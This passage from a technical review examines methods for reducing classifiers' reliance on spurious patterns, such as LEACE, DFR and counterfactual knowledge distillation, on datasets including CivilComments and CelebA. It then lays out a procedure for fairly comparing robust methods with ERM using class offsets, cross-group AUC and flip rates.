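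They then applied LEACE, which projects the feature vectors so that a linear classifier can no longer detect the chosen patterns in them. With the language model BERT, worst-group accuracy was 59.0% for ERM, 65.5% for LEACE and 70.7% for DFR. With RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, it was 55.7% for ERM, 64.6% for LEACE and 72.1% for DFR. Erasing the patterns improved worst-group accuracy less than leaving them in the features and refitting the final layer, as DFR does.

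This comparison is weaker evidence about reliance than it seems, partly because insults are real evidence of toxicity, so erasing them removes some of the core feature along with the spurious attribute. The same problem was obvious in film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "superb" and "terrible", and LEACE lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%.

DFR also changed the class balance. Its refitting data had equal numbers of each combination of pattern and label, so toxic comments were far more common there than in the training set. In the worked example, which uses the class prior and attribute gap of CivilComments, the Bayes-optimal rule scores 75.0% on the worst group. Perfectly erasing the attribute raises this to 79.2%, while dropping the class prior raises it to 91.3%. DFR could therefore beat LEACE by a wide margin even if LEACE removed every trace of the attribute. A fairer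 comparison would give the LEACE network a tuned class offset.

To measure reliance directly, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite texts without the patterns while keeping their labels, then recorded how much BERT's predicted probabilities changed. DFR reduced the average change by 62%. They did not run this test on LEACE or say which dataset the texts came from. DFR lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 62.1% to 37.9%, so if the texts came from that dataset, BERT's reliance on the patterns fell along with its worst-group accuracy.

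The rewrites usually removed several patterns at once. If predicted toxicity fell after a rewrite removed a religious word, part of the fall may have come from removing an insult in the same comment. A human reviewer checked 100 rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label.

### A worst-group ranking that reflects a trade-off

Another result from CivilComments shows that worst-group accuracy can differ even when overall group performance is almost the same. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with product of experts, in which a small model learns to predict the label from the patterns alone and the main network learns to account for the rest. They compared their ten patterns with ten single words chosen by a simple count of how strongly each word goes with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with the patterns and 69.3% with the words.

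However, average accuracy over all 16 groups was 77.6% with the patterns, 78.1% with the words and 77.7% for ERM. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues, the patterns gave higher accuracy on non-toxic comments and lower accuracy on toxic comments for all eight identities.

Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity. A higher threshold for calling any comment toxic would also produce the same signs in all 16 groups. Comparing the networks over a range of thresholds, or measuring accuracy on comments that mention no identity, would help decide between the two explanations.

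### Training on edited images

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares counterfactual knowledge distillation with Group DRO, DFR and two methods that suppress the attribute's direction in the features. Counterfactual knowledge distillation changes images until the network's prediction flips, uses these edits to find out what the network relies on, and adds edited images to the training data to break the link between attribute and label. It improved performance on new data more consistently than the other methods.

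That result fits the idea that using the attribute less improves accuracy. But the edited images also improve group balance by adding examples of rare combinations, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects.

The study also gave every method a validation set with the same strong spurious correlation as the training data, which left too few minority-group examples to choose settings reliably. The automatic method for finding groups, which clusters heatmaps of the network's predictions, worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. These problems affect any comparison that depends on group labels, including the one below.

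### A procedure for comparing a robust method with ERM

The worked example shows why a fair comparison needs several tests. Each row of the table describes one way a robust method might improve on ERM. The last three methods also drop the class prior. All figures are percentages, and the flip rate is given at the best class offset.

| What the method changes | Worst group, as trained | Worst group, best class offset | Cross-group AUC | Worst group, new layer on biased data | Worst group, new layer on balanced data | Flip rate |
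|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 57.5 | 77.9 | 86.1 | 57.5 | 93.3 | 20.9 |
| Threshold | 77.9 | 77.9 | 86.1 | 57.5 | 93.3 | 20.9 |
| Final layer ignores the attribute | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 57.5 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Backbone drops the attribute | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 0 |
| Backbone has a clearer core feature | 92.7 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 84.5 | 97.7 | 6.8 |

The experimenter should first tune a class offset for each network, using the validation labels that were used to choose the robust method's settings. Otherwise the comparison favors the robust method, because only that method used those labels. If tuned ERM matches the robust network's worst-group accuracy, a new threshold was enough to produce the gain, though the robust network may still have better features. If a clear gap remains, the threshold does not fully explain the gain. When there are few minority examples,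 the experimenter should repeat the tuning on random subsets of the validation data, because a single offset could create or hide a gap by chance.

A tuned offset gives only one point on a trade-off curve, so the next step is to compare the whole curves. If ERM's curve is at least as high everywhere, thresholding ERM can match or beat every trade-off the robust method offers. If the robust method's curve is higher, its scores rank examples differently from ERM's. A curve for ERM with a separate threshold for each attribute value is also useful. If this curve closes the gap, the gain did not require a new backbone or final layer.

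Cross-group AUC shows whether the two weak groups have become easier to separate without requiring a choice of threshold, which is its main advantage when validation data are scarce. It is also somewhat less noisy than accuracy. With CelebA's 180 test images of blond men, the standard error is roughly 1.5 points for an AUC near 90% and 2.6 points for an accuracy near 86%. If cross-group AUC does not rise, better separation of the weak groups cannot explain the gain in worst-group accuracy. If it rises while AUC within each attribute value stays the same, a clearer core feature is an unlikely explanation.

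An experimenter can test whether the backbone matters by freezing both backbones and fitting new final layers to them on the same held-out data. The fit on balanced data tests whether the core feature is available. If both backbones do equally well, the robust method's gain did not depend on a better backbone. The fit on biased data tests whether the attribute is still easy to use. A robust backbone that does better only in this second test has probably made the attribute harder to use without improving the core feature, as in the fourth row of the table. If it does better in both tests, as in the fifth row, making the attribute harder to use cannot be the whole explanation.

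None of the earlier steps changes the attribute, so the last one should change it. Because the flip rate depends on the threshold, the experimenter should first give each network its best class offset, and should also record how far the scores move. Control edits should keep the attribute's value, for example by replacing one water background with another.

If worst-group accuracy rises but the flips and score changes stay the same, reduced use of the attribute does not explain the gain. If the flips and score changes fall to the level of the control edits, the network no longer measurably uses the attribute in the edited form, though it may still use another form, as the unseen hulls suggest. Where no clean edit exists, as with gender in CelebA, the earlier steps can still rule out the threshold or the backbone as the explanation, but they cannot show how much the predictions depend on the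 attribute.
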